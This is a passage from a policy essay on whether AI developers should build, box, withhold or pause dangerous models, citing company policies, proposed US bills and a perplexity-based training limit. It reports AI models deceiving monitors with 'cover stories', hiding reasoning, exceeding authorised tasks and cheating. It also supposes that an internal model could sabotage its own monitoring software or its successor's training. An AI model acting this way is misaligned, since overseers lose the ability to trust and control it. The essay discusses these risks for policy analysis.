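Even if a box only delays a failure, people could use the delay to reduce the danger. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats safety knowledge as a stock that builds up over time and lowers every later risk. In Gan's model, the danger at any moment is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of having a system of the present ability in use, k is the danger of each step up in ability, v is how fast ability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. With Gan's numbers, a company that spends 5% of its computing power on safety research for a year multiplies all later danger by about 0.36.

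Waiting also carries its own risk, because a dangerous system has more time to do harm. Suppose a company could enlarge its model now, at a 39% risk of catastrophe, or first keep its present model in a box for a year, at a risk of 0.5% a month. If the year's research works as well as Gan assumes, waiting reduces the total risk to about 21%. If nobody learns anything, waiting raises it to about 43%.

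The company might also keep enlarging the model while it is in the box. If the year's research cuts the chance of a failure to 0.36 of what it was, but the harm from a failure doubles, the expected loss falls to 0.72 of its original level. If the harm triples, the expected loss rises to about 1.08 times its original level, and the climbing argument is right. Gan chose the numbers behind the 0.36 to match another group's scenario, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

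A developer could decide in advance not to make a boxed model more capable until researchers can explain what it has done so far. The third premise of the climbing argument would then be false for that developer. This policy would also limit the damage from the leak Christiano feared, since thieves could take nothing stronger than the model the researchers had been studying. But the developer would have to stick to it while competitors continued to make their models more capable.

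## Whether refusing to build, or building without releasing, is a real option

If a careful company refuses to build a dangerous system, a less careful one may build much the same system a few months later. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want everybody to stop, accept part of this competition objection when they warn in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* that a more reckless developer's AI would win out over a tightly constrained one.

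Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, relies on the objection to explain why his company builds AI. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". A November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing the third.

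A careful company that builds its own system reduces the overall risk only if doing so prevents its rival's system or makes it safer. Suppose the careful company's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the rival's has a 30% chance. If only the rival builds, the risk is 30%. If both build, and the two systems fail independently, the risk rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. To keep the total at 30%, the careful company would have to cut the rival's risk from 30% to about 22%.

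Amodei thinks a company can have that kind of influence. He hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices, in what he calls a "race to the top", and he denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. When somebody joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He also admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. That acceleration could cancel out the benefit of spreading safety practices. Nobody has measured either effect, and the report that the strategy has worked comes from Amodei, who chose it.

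### A reason every builder can give

Any company can use the competition objection, since each can regard itself as the careful one. If five companies go ahead because each believes it is more careful than the other four, at least four of them are wrong.

The least careful company also tends to set the pace. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* describes how a builder who is overconfident about alignment could see an enormous advantage in deploying first, leaving more cautious builders to either deploy too early themselves or arrive too late. The post calls this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic of several people who can each act alone decides for everybody. Its main advice to a company about to build such a system is not to build it.

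Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself because Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was winning the competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. This financial interest doesn't show that Amodei is wrong, but it is a good reason for outsiders to want more than his word that Anthropic would stop if it lost confidence.

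Being first may not be worth much if the system is unsafe. People who fear an authoritarian state with superintelligence mostly fear a government whose AI obeys it, so if the AI obeys nobody, it hardly matters which country built it.

How much this weakens the objection depends on the stakes. Suppose a superintelligence under a hostile government's control would be a loss of 40, and one under nobody's control a loss of 100, whoever built it. If the hostile government has a 20% chance of losing control of its system, the expected loss from letting it win is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100, or 52. Its opponents could then justify racing even with a 52% chance of losing control of their own system. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would instead be a loss of 1,000, they could justify racing only if that chance was below about 23%, which is close to the hostile government's 20%. When loss of control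 is by far the worst outcome, the decision depends mainly on which builder is safer, and racing probably makes both less safe.

The competition objection is therefore strongest for powerful but obedient systems, such as a model that finds security flaws for whoever runs it. A country would have good reason to worry if only its enemies had such a model. The objection is weakest for systems that might act against their makers, which are the ones Christiano and Arbital say nobody should build.

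Replacing a company that drops out may also be harder than the objection implies. A leading company's rivals learn from its products and publications, and some may steal its methods, as Christiano warned. So when a leader stops improving its methods, it also slows down anyone who would have copied them, which a company in fifth place would not do.

### One company and all companies

People can consistently believe that all the companies should stop together but that one company should not stop while the others continue.

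If five companies each build a system with an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 41%. If one company drops out and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 34%. That is a real improvement, but the company gives up its whole business for it, and the improvement disappears if customers and staff move to a more reckless competitor. If all five drop out, the danger from these systems is gone, and no company loses ground to another.

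Companies showed in 2026 that they can briefly halt training without their rivals doing the same. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) cites an essay in which OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, say the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic says it delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. Neither company collapsed, and OpenAI released new flagship models in November. These cases are much weaker evidence about what would happen to a company that stopped for years.

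Amodei's own plan goes from one company to all of them. It has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei notes that some kinds of agreement are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree to do.
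3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei calls this "pacing", and says it does not mean halting training. He opposed the 2023 proposals for a pause because he thought nobody could have done much with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are very informative, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reason to slow down now, but it also supports building, because on his account researchers needed models that can misbehave in order to learn how to prevent it.

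Companies might agree to a shared containment standard more readily than to a ban, because they could continue their research. *How Do We Align an AGI* suggests that every organisation able to build a human-level AI should do its research inside a box that meets an agreed standard. Each would accept the same level of risk, so none would gain an advantage by using a weaker box. Even this is likely to be difficult, according to the post, and without outside inspections it would be hard to catch an organisation that secretly used a weaker box.

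A company that says it builds only because others would do so anyway should welcome a binding rule for everyone. Anthropic's record is mixed. In October, *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. A month later, Amodei proposed that the law include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, controls on the pace of development, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If Congress passed these measures, they would be much more demanding than the draft bill.

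### Keeping a finished model inside the company

A company may look for a middle course by building the system and using it internally without releasing it. This is not boxing, since the company may hardly confine the system while using it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are now debating this among themselves. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 24), Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told her that these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expects that models smarter than people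 "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Mills's sources are anonymous and a small fraction of the two companies' staff, so her report doesn't establish how common these doubts are, but it usefully describes the choices. The companies could keep future models of this kind for internal use only, or they could sell narrower products, such as ones for business, science or mathematics, so that customers benefit from the model without free access to it. Some staff want to stop training new models altogether, while others think researchers can fix the problems.

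Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how its own staff use a model. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic is right about this because of the work models do inside the company. Infobae reported in October, citing a securities filing by Anthropic, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to the company's projects in September. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Even without being released to customers, a misaligned model in that position could leave a flaw in the software that monitors it or bias the training of its successor.

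An internal model may also have easier access to valuable targets than a released one. A customer's copy of Claude might have access to that customer's email and calendar. A model doing research inside an AI company may reach the code for training new models, the computers that run it (as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident), and perhaps the stored models. However, the company can monitor its internal models more closely if it chooses to.

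Withholding a model makes it a more attractive target for theft, because a thief would get something more powerful than anything on the market. But withholding also reduces the number of computers and people that handle the model.

Secrecy is another problem. Thousands of outsiders can test a released model and publish its faults, but for an internal model they depend on what the company chooses to report. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other organisations complained to the leaders of the US Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do (ARI, 2026). Embedded evaluators would help if they could publish their findings.

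Withholding a model does prevent some harm. Criminals can't use it, and a fault that would show up once in a billion conversations may never appear if only a few thousand employees use the model. A narrower product might keep much of this protection. If a company sold only proofs that a checker had accepted, customers couldn't ask the model for a computer virus or be persuaded by it to do something foolish. But the company would still have to run the full model on its own machines to produce the proofs, so the danger inside the company would remain.

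### Two models that companies held back

In one of the best-known cases of withholding in 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

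In that case, Anthropic mainly worried about what other people would do with the model. Restricting access was a reasonable response because it gave defenders a head start on attackers. Within about two months, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had delayed release and changed the safeguards, but had not concluded that such a model should never be released.

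With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, the danger came from the model itself. OpenAI had planned an October release, but Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, said the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks its users had authorised. Instead of fixing it for release, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

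Each company made its decision after building the model. Supporters of containment can say that testing worked as it should, because OpenAI found a fault before it reached customers. Those who accept the do-not-build argument can answer that OpenAI had by then spent weeks or months running a deceptive model on its own computers, where thieves could have stolen it. This answer is stronger for GPT-6.1 Astra than for Mythos Preview, because OpenAI distrusted the model itself, while the concern about Mythos Preview was mostly about who might use it.

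Anthropic says it delayed training a model so that it could improve security first, when there was not yet a model that could escape or be stolen. This comes closer to what Christiano recommends. Such delays attract much less attention than a cancelled product, and outsiders can't easily check them.

### Company promises about training

Whether a company would refuse to build a dangerous system depends partly on whether its safety rules cover development or only release, because a rule about release doesn't stop the company from building the system.

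Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that a new version had dropped this central promise. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told the magazine that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. According to Time, the company now promised to delay development only if it both considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

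That is a much weaker promise, since a company in second place could build anything. But the first condition may already hold, because Anthropic was in the lead by September, according to Karpf. Amodei said in November that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. That sounds stronger, but he gave no test for deciding when that point had come.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, bases its safeguard requirements on how dangerous a model's capabilities are. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

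Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework at first focused mainly on security and deployment. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The February 2025 version said that whether the company adopted the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

None of the three companies treated release as the only dangerous step, but each wrote rules that it may relax if a competitor relaxes its own. This is understandable, because a company may fear that its caution will achieve nothing if nobody else is cautious. But it means that one reckless developer can lead all the others to loosen their rules, and that the promises are least reliable when competition is fiercest, which is when people would most need them.

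OpenAI has tightened its practice since the summer. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) cites a November report in which the company says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour, and has postponed releases and paused training to strengthen security. Those actions count for more than the wording of a policy, but the company chose them itself after a serious incident and could choose differently next time.

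### What a law could require

A law can bind every developer, including careless ones, which no single company can do. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September asked for mandatory government standards and for independent examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally". Such examination would also cover models that companies use internally but don't release.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how early the government could act.

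Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing system, which would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. But a company could train a model, fail to get approval, and still have a powerful system on its servers. The threat of refusal would discourage companies from building models they couldn't sell, though less so if the models were valuable for internal research.

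Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent organisations to do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues say this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

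Of the three, this draft comes closest to making joint abstention possible. By limiting inputs such as computing power, a regulator could stop a dangerous project before there was a model to steal. At least within the United States, no company would have to trust its competitors to hold back. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development. The draft also can't bind foreign governments, so Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would remain, as would his third step.

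None of these bills is law. For now, American companies decide for themselves whether to start training a system, though the government puts some pressure on them over its release.

### A limit that applies during training

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that developers agree on when to stop training (Pachocki, 2026). He suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers can compute it during pretraining, the first stage of training, so they could stop a run before the model became too capable, whereas a rule about release applies only once the model exists.

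The figures are usually logarithms, and lower is better. The Rupture Brief gives a score of about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and says that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with the first score typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and a model with the second score about 47%.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68, and the main ways of checking a model's alignment to get worse at the same time. He wants developers to commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor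 to reading a model's written reasoning. He does not say exactly where the limit should be.

There may not be much time to decide. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate, but takes less than five months at the new one. The acceleration also means that a company that pauses for three months now gives up as much progress, by this measure, as it would once have given up in 21 months.

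Critics found several faults in the proposal. One is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 30. If one model splits the passage into 40 tokens and the other into 50, their scores per token are 0.75 and 0.60, and the second looks far more advanced. Davidmanheim says this would put Anthropic at a disadvantage because it uses more tokens per word. Several people at OpenAI replied that adjusting for this is easy, and they seem to be right. Comparing companies that test on different private code is harder, as Kaplan pointed out in a December 4 reply.

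A more serious objection is that models gain much of their ability after pretraining. Kaplan noted that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had nearly the same pretraining score, about 0.904. Yet Anthropic's capability index puts them at 127 and 142.5. The difference came from the reward-based training that follows pretraining. If companies agreed to limit only pretraining, Kaplan expects them to do more reward-based training instead, which he warns may be more dangerous. Many researchers blame this training for models that cheat and break rules, so a badly designed limit could produce models that are just as capable and less trustworthy.

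Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, added that a limit on models lets companies keep improving their methods. The improvements would accumulate during the pause, and a thief could use all of them at once, as Christiano also fears. Stein-Perlman would rather limit companies' computing power or, failing that, make them wait before deployment. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most measures, but agrees that a rule about pretraining alone is not enough. Davidmanheim would stop all training until developers had settled on rules.

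Pachocki mentioned "other measurements", so developers could extend the limit to later training. That would not answer Stein-Perlman's last objection, that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that continuing is safe. If nobody knows how when companies reach the first limit, they will have to choose between stopping indefinitely, which Amodei rejects, and crossing the limit on weak evidence.
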